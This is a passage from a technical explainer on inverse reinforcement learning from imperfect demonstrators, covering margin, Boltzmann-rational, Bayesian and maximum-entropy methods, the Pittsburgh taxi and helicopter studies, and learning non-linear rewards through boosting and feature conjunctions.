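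Ziebart and colleagues don't spell out the mechanism, but adding a third road to the example is enough to show one. Suppose the driver takes A four times, B three times and C three times. With equal rewards, every slack is 1. If A's reward rises by a small amount $a$, the slack on the four A trips falls to $1 - a$, but on the six other trips it rises to $1 + a$, and the average becomes

$$0.4(1 - a) + 0.6(1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a.$$

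Favouring any one road, or any two over the third, is worse than treating all three equally, so the method gives them the same reward. Squaring the slacks doesn't help. The method favours a road only if it gets more than half of the trips, and between two points in a city there may be many plausible routes, none with a majority. The slack variables allow for occasional mistakes, but when choices are widely spread, the method can fail to learn from them, just as it would if it assumed exact optimality.

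In a real city the problem is milder, because different trips share the same features and trips with a clear favourite route can still determine the weights. Ziebart and colleagues compared the methods on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, collected over 12 weeks. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles of each road type and number of left turns, and tested the predictions on 7,403 held-out trips. The margin method's predicted routes shared 75.3% of their distance with the routes that drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed the fastest route and 78.8% for Ziebart and colleagues' own probabilistic model. The three methods predicted at least 90% of the distance correctly on 46.6%, 43.1% and 53.0% of trips, respectively. The margin method was therefore useful on imperfect data, though the comparison doesn't establish how much of its disadvantage came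 from drivers' mistakes.

Two later papers weaken the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal. In *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009) extended methods that learn a planner's costs from demonstrations to handle noisy and imperfect demonstrations, and tested the result on a large outdoor robot over hundreds of kilometres. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun use a probabilistic method instead of a margin, and require a demonstration to be only locally optimal, meaning better than small variations on it. A driver's route can meet this requirement even if a completely different route would have been better.

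### The demonstrator's level as a ceiling

An algorithm can run without trouble on flawed demonstrations and still produce a flawed learner, and feature matching is the plainest example. To match the feature totals of the driver who took A nine times and B once, the learner must also take B on 10% of its trips. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, the driver and the learner both average 0.9 per trip, while always taking A would earn 1.

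The suboptimality gap of a policy is the best achievable expected reward minus the policy's own, so this driver's gap is 0.1. A learner that matches the driver's feature expectations to within $\epsilon$ can get at most $\epsilon$ more expected reward than the driver, so its gap is at least $0.1 - \epsilon$. More demonstrations reduce $\epsilon$ but don't change the driver's gap. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same limit as a performance "ceiling" that remains even with perfect imitation.

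The demonstrator's performance limits some early methods more strictly than others. Abbeel and Ng's list of policies would here include "always take A". A user who knows that A is better can choose that policy, but the improvement then comes from the user's knowledge, not from the demonstrations. Maximum margin planning can improve on this driver without the user's help, because it gives A the higher reward and the planner then always takes A.

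But planning with an inferred reward corrects the demonstrator's mistakes only when they are less common than the right choice. If a driver has never noticed road A, the better route, and takes road B on all ten trips, the margin method produces a reward that favors B, so the learner avoids A too. Later methods can outperform the demonstrator more reliably, but they need additional information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations.

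In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, spending 6.0% of the time in collisions. The learner picked up this habit and spent 5.4% of the time in collisions. The learned weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.009, even though the demonstrator had not been trying to hit anyone. When a demonstrator did try to hit other cars, the learner spent more time in collisions than the demonstrator, 13.3% against 11.7%.

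The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, also measured the effect on physical robots, using demonstrations that contained unnecessary detours. The resulting policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk, a measure of how abruptly a motion changes. When 80% of the data contained detours, the robot took 29% longer. These policies copy actions without inferring a reward, so the figures don't carry over directly to IRL, but they suggest that training smooths out some irregular errors while leaving a consistent detour almost unchanged.

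### Why real demonstrations are imperfect

People who demonstrate a task to a robot usually control it remotely, and *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) lists operator expertise, perceptual cues and interface design as strong influences on their performance. The interface alone can make a competent person look clumsy. In a Maniformer experiment, operators picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds with hand controllers that switched between body parts, and 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the base and head and software moved the waist. In a simulated reaching task with a small target, a 200-millisecond delay doubled the average time from about 13 to 26 seconds, because operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and corrected. An observer who ignored the delay and assumed the operators were optimal would have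 to conclude that they preferred to pause.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, point out that such a demonstrator may be optimal given the actions available to it. A joystick that moves a robot arm along only a few axes at a time forces the operator into slow, separate movements, while the robot can move all its joints at once. In their experiment, a real arm took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object when it imitated the operator, but 12 seconds when its reward was based on progress towards the goal instead of the operator's actions. Optimality depends on which actions are available, so an algorithm that wrongly assumes the operator had the robot's full set will interpret the operator's restrictions as preferences. Giving the algorithm the operator's actual set would solve this, but Li and colleagues note that it may be unknown.

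Skill also matters, and it changes with practice. Six of the Maniformer team's operators went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. A person can also complete a task but demonstrate it poorly, by relying on touch or quick corrections that the robot lacks. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) found that robots succeeded more often after learning from novices trained in how to demonstrate than from untrained ones, and that the trained novices kept the skill for two months. The effect of fatigue is harder to assess. In the Maniformer team's tests, operators reported discomfort after about 62 minutes at a flat screen and after only 19 in a virtual-reality headset, but the tests did not measure how much worse the demonstrations became.

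Sometimes the behaviour only looks inconsistent because the demonstrator knows more than the observer. In another of the team's experiments, an operator could see a block that was outside the robot's camera view, and reached for it with whichever robot hand was nearer. Every choice was correct, but in the recordings the same camera image sometimes preceded a left-hand reach and sometimes a right-hand one. A policy trained on these recordings chose the correct hand 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the operator first had the robot lean over to look for the block, so that the camera recorded it too, the trained policy chose correctly 100% of the time. An observer who assumed exact optimality would wrongly infer from the first set of recordings that the operator was indifferent between the hands, the same mistake as with the ten choices at the junction.

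In large datasets, the demonstrators also differ from one another. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) used six operators of varying proficiency. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that may slip when the robot tries it. People can also want different things. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one reward to all 25 taxi drivers, although some may have cared more about fuel and others about time. If nine drivers always take road A and a tenth always takes road B, one trip from each gives the same record as ten trips by a single driver who took road B once by mistake, even though none of the ten drivers made a mistake.

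## Treating mistakes as random noise

An observer who assumes exact optimality has to conclude that a driver who took road A nine times and road B once doesn't care which road to take. To infer the obvious preference, the observer needs a behavioural model under which people make mistakes, but make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its expected future reward:

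$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour approaches optimality. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's states at a given temperature. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the formula is also used to model human decision-making, citing a 1959 book by Luce.

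### Nine choices to one

With two roads, the formula makes the ratio of the probabilities $e^{\beta(Q_A - Q_B)}$. If the driver takes A with probability $p$, the probability of the ten recorded choices is $p^9(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.9$. The ratio is then 9, so the best estimate is

$$Q_A - Q_B = \frac{\ln 9}{\beta} \approx \frac{2.2}{\beta}.$$

Assuming exact optimality, the estimated difference in reward between the two roads was zero. The Boltzmann-rational estimate also depends on how consistently the driver chose one road over the other. The difference is $6.9/\beta$ for a record of 999 to 1 and $0.41/\beta$ for a record of six to four. When the driver took three roads four, three and three times, maximum margin planning had to treat them all alike, but the Boltzmann-rational model puts the first road ahead of each of the others by $0.29/\beta$.

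Behaviour at the junction reveals only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value. A careful driver with a weak preference and a careless one with a strong preference can therefore take A equally often. Many methods set $\beta$ to 1, which does no harm if the goal is to reproduce the behaviour, but a wrong value can distort conclusions about what the driver wants. If a driver takes A ten times out of ten, the best estimate of the difference is infinite. Capping the rewards or penalising large ones keeps it finite.

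The model also implies that people err less often when the difference between their options is larger. With $\beta = 1$, a driver picks the better of two roads 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1, and 99.3% of the time if it is better by 5. This is plausible for errors of judgement, but less so for a driver who misses a turning because a lorry hid the sign, since the lorry is just as likely to be there when the stakes are high.

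### The same formula in economics

Economists derived this formula without assuming any mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to McFadden's 1973 model of single choices, which Rust extended to sequences of choices in 1987. In these models, the reward for each option has a part the observer can model and a "shock" $\varepsilon$ that only the person choosing can see. For example, the driver might want a coffee today from a shop on road B. The driver always takes the road with the highest $Q + \varepsilon$, but the choices look random to an observer who doesn't know about the coffee.

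Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale $\sigma$. The difference between two such shocks follows a logistic distribution, so

$$P(A) = P(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A \leq Q_A - Q_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_A - Q_B)/\sigma}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two actions, with $\beta = 1/\sigma$.

The two interpretations fit the ten choices equally well but differ on whether the driver could have done better. If $Q_B = 0$ and $Q_A = 2.20\sigma$, the driver takes A on nine trips in ten. If the trip on B was a mistake, the driver averages $1.98\sigma$ per trip but would earn $2.20\sigma$ by always taking A. If the driver had a good reason to take B, the average including the shocks is $\sigma \ln(e^{Q_A/\sigma} + e^{Q_B/\sigma}) = 2.30\sigma$, and a learner that always takes A does worse than the driver.

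### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Once a model assigns a probability to each record of behaviour, Bayes' theorem can turn the record into a probability for each reward. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took this approach in 2007. They start with a prior $P(R)$, which expresses what the observer believes about the reward beforehand, and update it with the observed choices $(s_i, a_i)$:

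$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i, a_i; R)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q^*(s_i, a; R)}}.$$

$Q^*$ is the expected total reward if the demonstrator takes the given action and then acts optimally under $R$. The probabilities of the separate choices multiply because the model assumes that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy and errs independently each time.

An indifferent driver would produce this record of ten choices with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, and one who prefers A by $2.2/\beta$ would produce it with probability $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or about 0.039. An observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should favour the second by about 40 to 1.

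This result requires the denominator in the formula. Ramachandran and Amir treat the denominator as a constant, although it depends on $R$. Without it, the score for the ten choices would be $e^{\beta(9Q_A + Q_B)}$, which is highest when both roads have the largest value allowed, so the preference for A disappears.

Their reward is a list with one number per state and needs no hand-chosen features. The method therefore dropped both assumptions three years after Abbeel and Ng's paper. The prior partly replaces the features used in other methods by specifying which rewards are plausible. A Laplacian prior, sharply peaked at zero, suits problems where most states have negligible rewards. For adventure games, where an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and it did significantly better than priors that treat each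 state separately. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. If the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior.

The posterior distribution has no simple formula, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples from it. It starts from a random list of rewards and repeatedly proposes small changes. If the current policy is no longer optimal under the new rewards, PolicyWalk repairs it with a few steps of a standard planning algorithm. It always accepts a change that makes the rewards more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. After many steps, the average of the samples estimates the mean reward. To act well on average over the remaining uncertainty, a learner can plan with this mean, because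 the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards.

In tests on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, the demonstrators were a learner stopped shortly before it reached the optimal policy and a planner that looked too few steps ahead. The Bayesian method came substantially closer than Ng and Russell's to the true rewards and the best policy. Larger problems are harder for the Bayesian method. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the sampler is fast when rewards are at most of order $1/N$ for $N$ states, and argue that one can rescale them afterwards. But shrinking the rewards without raising $\beta$ makes the assumed demonstrator more random, and raising $\beta$ to compensate removes the guarantee of speed. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had so far demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively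 simple environments.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching works with imperfect demonstrators, but usually many probability distributions over paths match the demonstrator's average feature totals $\tilde f$. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) \ln P(\zeta)$, where $P(\zeta)$ is the probability of path $\zeta$. Entropy is highest when all paths are equally likely, so this distribution favours some paths over others only as much as matching the totals requires.

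The form of the solution follows from a short calculation. Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature totals of path $\zeta$. Attach a multiplier $w_i$ to each feature's matching condition and a multiplier $\lambda$ to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln P(\zeta) - 1 + w \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},$$

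where $Z(w)$ is the sum of $e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}$ over all paths. This is a Boltzmann formula for whole paths, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. The multipliers play the role of reward weights, and the reward is linear because the method matches totals of the chosen features. A different set of features would produce a different reward.

To find the weights, one maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths, $L(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(w)$. Its gradient is

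$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta,$$

the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's. Take the ten choices, with one feature that equals 1 on road A. The driver's average is 0.9. At $w = 0$ the model takes A half the time, so the gradient is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and the weight rises. It stops at $w = \ln 9$, where the model also takes A 90% of the time. When actions have certain outcomes, $L$ has no false peaks for the search to get stuck on. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out in their 2009 follow-up that the per-action formula with $Q^*$ lacks this advantage.

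At the solution the feature totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and the fitted policy can do no better than the demonstrator. A planner that uses the fitted weights as a reward can do better by always taking A.

### Counting paths without listing them

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm gets the model's feature totals from two passes through the states. The backward pass starts from the destination, with $Z_s = 1$ there, and works out the total weight of all the paths that lead on from each state:

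$$Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{R(s)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}.$$

The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is then $Z_{s,a}/Z_s$. The forward pass begins with the driver in the starting state, uses these action probabilities to calculate the probability of being in each state at the next step, and repeats this up to a fixed horizon. Summing each state's probabilities over all steps gives the expected number of visits to it. Multiplying these visits by the state's features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals for the gradient.

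Ziebart and colleagues use an example with three paths to show how the path model differs from the per-action model with $Q^*$. A driver can take path 3 directly to the destination, or a shared road that forks into paths 1 and 2. All three paths have the same reward. In the per-action model, the two actions at the start are equally good, so each has a probability of 50%, and paths 1 and 2 get 25% each. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. With all rewards at zero, the backward pass computes a weight of 2 at the fork and 1 on path 3, so the driver takes the shared road with probability 2/3.

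In the per-action model, a path loses probability merely because it has more junctions. The most rewarding route may then not be the most probable one, and an observer may mistake the layout of the roads for a preference. The path model has a similar weakness. If the map splits path 1 into two lanes and counts them as separate paths, each of the four paths gets 25%, so the road with the two lanes now gets half of the traffic.

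The contrast depends on how the per-action model calculates future value. $Q^*$ is the value of an action if the driver makes no mistakes afterward. In the economists' model, the driver expects new shocks at the fork, where two roads give two chances of a good shock. The fork is therefore worth $\sigma \ln 2$ more than a single road, which makes the shared road twice as likely as path 3. With this value in place of $Q^*$, noise at each action gives each path a probability of one third, as noise over whole paths does.

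### When actions have random outcomes

The 2008 method handles randomness outside the driver's control, such as traffic, only approximately. It multiplies each path's weight $e^{w \cdot f_\zeta}$ by the probabilities of the outcomes along that path, on the assumption that chance has a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose a shortcut crosses a railway. It has a reward of 2 if the gate is open and −2 if it is closed, with equal probability, and the ordinary road has a reward of 0. The shortcut's weight is $(e^2 + e^{-2})/2 \approx 3.76$, against 1 for the ordinary road, so the model predicts that drivers will take the shortcut 79% of the time, although both routes have an average reward of 0. This happens because the exponential gives lucky outcomes too much influence. If a driver actually takes each route half the time, the fitted reward will include a false penalty for the shortcut.

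Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which randomness counts. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the demonstrator knew at that time. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, this removes the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment itself. The new backward pass is

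$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The new recursion averages the values $V$ over the possible outcomes, whereas the old one averaged their exponentials. The shortcut and the ordinary road now both have value 0, so the model predicts an even split. When outcomes are certain, the two methods are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. Apart from discounting and the scale $\sigma$, the new recursion also matches the one Rawat and Rust derive for economists' models of sequential choice.

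Ziebart and colleagues simulated five flawed flights by adding noise to a controller that kept a helicopter hovering. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the flights optimal. The controller built from the causal-entropy weights was at least as good as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. Causal entropy became the standard version of the method, and Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very large numbers of players.

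### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The best early evidence for noise models on real behaviour is Ziebart and colleagues' Pittsburgh taxi study, which also supplied the comparison with maximum margin planning. The GPS records covered over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The researchers split them into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the rest. To save time, they fitted the path model to a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible route.

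| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Noise per action, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Noise per action, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

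On the 90% measure, maximum entropy beats maximum margin planning by 6.4 percentage points. The better per-action result beats it by 4.2 points, so most of the gain comes from treating choices as noisy, and a smaller part from placing the noise on whole paths. Treating choices as noisy also makes it possible to calculate how likely a route is, which neither of the first two models can do. With these probabilities, the researchers could also estimate a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

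The study dropped the assumption that drivers were optimal but kept the reward linear, as a weighted sum of the 22 route features. The weights could be read as penalties in seconds, and the model added a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which discouraged routes made of many short streets.

Better features helped more than changing the noise model. When Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, the share of trips matched to at least 90% rose to 61.0%. The fastest-route model scored 44.0% on this test and 43.12% on the earlier one, so the two tests were probably similarly difficult.

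### Good turns on a bad route

Noise over all paths is a poor explanation for a skilled driver on a bad route, because better routes should have been far more probable. Levine and Koltun's method, which requires only local optimality, starts from the maximum-entropy formula and replaces the sum over all paths with an approximation around the demonstrated one. If $g$ is the gradient of the path's total reward with respect to the actions, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $d$ is the number of action variables, the log-probability becomes

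$$\tfrac{1}{2} g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln |{-H}| - \tfrac{d}{2} \ln 2\pi.$$

A reward scores well if the demonstration lies near a peak (small $g$) and the peak is sharp (strongly negative $H$). For example, if the only action is the car's position $u$ in its lane and the reward is $-\frac{k}{2}(u - c)^2$, the formula reduces to the log density of a normal distribution with mean $c$ and variance $1/k$. The best $c$ is then the driver's average position, and a steadier driver gets a larger $k$.

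Levine and Koltun's method converged to the correct policy in a navigation task with only locally optimal examples, while the 2008 maximum-entropy method did not, even with 64 examples. They tried both a linear reward and one based on a Gaussian process, a flexible non-linear model, and the linear version needed fewer examples when the features suited it. They also reproduced three human driving styles in a simulator, with uneven accuracy. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h against the human's 158.2, while the learned tailgater averaged 97.5 against 115.3. The method needs smooth features and actions with deterministic outcomes. It also learns less than other methods from globally optimal demonstrations, because it compares them only with nearby alternatives.

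### The flight the pilot meant to fly

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, inferred the intended trajectory instead of a reward. An expert pilot flew each aerobatic manoeuvre several times with a model helicopter, making different mistakes each time. Coates and colleagues treated each flight as a noisy copy of one hidden, ideal trajectory that roughly obeys the helicopter's dynamics. Their algorithm alternates between aligning the flights in time and estimating the trajectory and the size of the errors. Averaging the flights moment by moment would have failed, because the pilot flew them at different speeds and the average might have been physically impossible.

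Independent noise could not explain the helicopter's slow drift away from its spot during a manoeuvre, because a helicopter that was too far east at one moment was still too far east at the next. The researchers added a separate drift term for each flight. They also included the pilot's knowledge that the helicopter stays in place during a good flip.

The resulting controller often flew better than the pilot. In repeated rolls, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the previous best controller, which followed a hand-written trajectory. It also flew the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, on its first attempt. Hand-written trajectories for that manoeuvre had failed repeatedly. This success depended on the pilot's errors differing between flights, or on someone knowing enough to correct the errors that recurred.

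### A skill level for each demonstrator

A single $\beta$ for a whole dataset treats a novice and an expert as equally reliable. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator $i$ its own inverse temperature $\beta_i$ and its own error $\epsilon_i$ in the reward weights. Demonstrator $i$ then acts on the weights $w + \epsilon_i$ instead of the shared, true weights $w$. The gradient for the shared weights is

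$$\sum_i \beta_i \big(\tilde f_i - \bar f_i\big),$$

where $\tilde f_i$ holds the demonstrator's observed feature totals and $\bar f_i$ those that the model predicts. More precise demonstrators thus have more influence. If one driver takes A nine times in ten and another six times in ten, and both have the same reward, the first driver's $\beta$ is $\ln 9 / \ln 1.5$, or about 5.4 times, the second's. The method needs to know who gave each demonstration but not who is skilled.

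In gridworlds with five simulated demonstrators, the method's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but had the wrong rewards, which suggests that the error terms matter at least as much as the separate temperatures. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with imprecise and biased demonstrators, the method achieved 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return without further access to the simulator, compared with 0.81 times for a comparable method without the skill estimates.

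The shared weights may not be the true ones. Suppose one demonstrator acts as if a road were worth 2 and another as if it were worth 0. A shared reward of 1 with errors of +1 and −1 fits this behaviour exactly, and so does a shared reward of 0 with errors of 2 and 0. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large squared errors, which favours the first answer, the average of the two values. Individual biases partly cancel in such an average, but a bias that every demonstrator has becomes part of the shared reward.

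### The same mistake every time

All models that treat choices as independent share this limitation. In the earlier example, the driver has never noticed the better road A and takes road B on all ten trips. If the driver preferred A by $2.2/\beta$ and made independent mistakes, this record would have a probability of one in ten billion, so the observer concludes that the driver prefers B. A hundred more trips on B would make the observer more certain, because the model treats each trip as new evidence even though the driver is repeating a single mistake.

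Assuming a less careful driver doesn't help explain ten choices of B in a row. Even a driver who chose at random would do this only once in 1,024 attempts on average, while a driver who strongly preferred B would almost certainly do it.

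## What a linear reward cannot express, and rewards that combine features

Noise models change how behaviour follows from a reward, but most methods that use them still compute the reward as a weighted sum of features. If the true reward has a different form, even a driver who never makes a mistake can look erratic.

Suppose a driver likes to go fast, except near police cars. Let $a$ be 1 when the car is going fast and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 when no police car is near and 0 when there is one. The driver's rewards are

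$$r(0,0) = 0, \qquad r(0,1) = 0, \qquad r(1,0) = -1, \qquad r(1,1) = +1,$$

where the first number in each bracket is $a$ and the second is $b$. The driver therefore goes fast when there are no police and slows down when there are.

A linear reward in these features has the form $c + w_a a + w_b b$. With no police about, the driver prefers (1,1) to (0,1), which requires

$$c + w_a + w_b > c + w_b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_a > 0.$$

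Near a police car, the driver prefers (0,0) to (1,0), which requires

$$c > c + w_a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_a < 0.$$

The weight on $a$ would have to be both positive and negative, so no linear reward in $a$ and $b$ explains this driver's choices. The weight on $b$ cancels in both comparisons, and more demonstrations would only repeat the contradiction.

The earlier algorithms still return an answer. Suppose a police car is nearby half the time, regardless of what the driver does. The driver then goes fast half the time, so a maximum-entropy model with these two features sets $w_a$ to zero and gives fast and slow equal probability at every moment. Its predictions for this perfectly consistent driver are the same as for one who doesn't care about speed. Feature matching can do worse. A learner that goes fast only next to police cars has the same average features as the driver, 0.5 for each,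 but its average reward is −0.5 instead of +0.5. The closest weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by 0.5 in every state, so the bound for nearly linear rewards allows an average loss of 1 per step, which is exactly what this learner loses.

Adding the product $ab$ as a third feature solves the problem:

$$r = -a + 2ab.$$

This gives −1 for going fast near police, $-1 + 2 = 1$ for going fast elsewhere, and 0 for going slowly. The reward is linear in $a$ and $ab$, so all the earlier algorithms work again.

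The hard part of using a linear reward is therefore choosing the features. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n - 1$ possible products, or 1,023 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. A weighted sum of a constant and all these products can express any reward that depends only on these features, but it needs as many weights as a table with one entry for each combination of feature values. Restricting the list to pairs leaves only 435 products for thirty features, but a preference may depend on three features at once. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell (2009) describe designing a rich enough set of features as one of the hardest and slowest parts of building a robot. Three lines of research tried to automate feature design.

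### Boosting

Boosting builds a complicated function by adding up simple ones, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) applied it to maximum margin planning, whose linear cost they called "arguably the most restrictive assumption made in this framework". Their method, MMPBoost, uses costs, which are negative rewards, and repeats five steps.

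1. Fit the weights on the current features, as in maximum margin planning.
2. Use the planner to find the best path under the resulting costs, with the usual adjustment that makes paths away from the demonstration more attractive.
3. Label each point on the planner's path +1, meaning that its cost should rise, and each point on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a simple classifier, such as a small decision tree, to predict these labels from the original features.
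5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, add its output to the list of features, and return to step 1.

In the police example, suppose the current weights favour speed everywhere, so the planner also drives fast past police cars. With no police about, the planner and the driver do the same thing, and their labels cancel. Near police, the labels are +1 for fast and −1 for slow. A tree can fit them by first checking the speed. It returns −1 if the car is slow. If the car is fast, it returns +1 near police and 0 elsewhere. In the next round, the planner can use the cost

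$$2 - 1.5a + \text{tree}(a,b),$$

which is 0.5 for driving fast with no police about, 1 for driving slowly and 1.5 for driving fast near police. The cheapest choice is now always the driver's own.

Ratliff and colleagues first tested MMPBoost on paths that people had drawn on an aerial photograph. The only inputs were the grey-scale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Maximum margin planning could not find a useful weighted sum of these, so it gave nearly the same cost to the whole map and planned straight lines. MMPBoost matched the human paths well on a region it had not trained on, and its first new feature was largely a road detector. MMPBoost also beat the linear method when the linear method had extra features hand-designed for these images. The second test used 301 short stretches of driving by an experienced operator who remotely controlled a large off-road robot. After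 a few rounds, the learned costs reproduced the operator's paths better than costs that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests.

LEARCH, the method in *Learning to Search*, is a simpler successor. Many route planners require positive costs, so LEARCH adds each new function to the logarithm of the cost and takes the exponential before planning. In its simplest version, the cost is $e^{w \cdot \phi}$. On a similar grey-scale image, this version learned to follow the demonstrated behaviour within six rounds, while the linear method again planned the shortest path. The exponential helps because it lets costs vary by orders of magnitude, so a long detour can have the lowest total cost. But it doesn't change which of two cells has the lower cost, so the exponential of a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can't represent the police example any better than the sum itself. Representing it requires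 trees or other functions that combine features.

Such functions often overfitted, improving on the training paths and getting worse on others. The best version of LEARCH mostly took linear steps and occasionally added a new feature in the form of a regression tree, which is a decision tree that predicts numbers. Ratliff and colleagues noticed that the result resembled the costs engineers wrote by hand, which were mostly linear with a few special cases.

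They used LEARCH to produce maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, from satellite images, aerial laser scans and example paths drawn by people. Crusher drove more than 600 km autonomously with these maps in monitored tests. On two courses, they compared the learned maps with hand-tuned ones, using the vehicle's onboard sensors to score the difficulty of the terrain it crossed.

| Course and map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total terrain cost | Highest terrain cost |
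|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| Course 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Course 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Course 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Course 2, no overhead map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher took slightly longer routes but drove faster than with the hand-tuned maps, and its total terrain cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. These results are evidence for learning costs from demonstrations. They are weaker evidence for non-linear costs than the photograph experiments, because the hand-tuned maps were not learned by a linear method.

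### Conjunctions of simple features

MMPBoost adds features but has no mechanism for ignoring irrelevant ones. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) start from a large collection of simple features and build only the conjunctions that help explain the demonstrations. A conjunction joins features with "and", as in "fast and near police". For yes-or-no features, it is a product of features and their opposites.

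The method alternates between two steps. A quadratic program first finds a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal and stays close to what the current features can express. A regression tree then approximates this reward by splitting the states on one simple feature at a time. According to *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method keeps only part of the tree if that part fits nearly as well. Each leaf corresponds to a conjunction and becomes a feature for the next round. The police example needs only three leaves: "slow" with reward 0, "fast and no police" with reward 1, and "fast and police" with reward −1. The reward is still a weighted sum, but the algorithm has chosen its features. The reward also carries over to any new environment where the simple features have a meaning.

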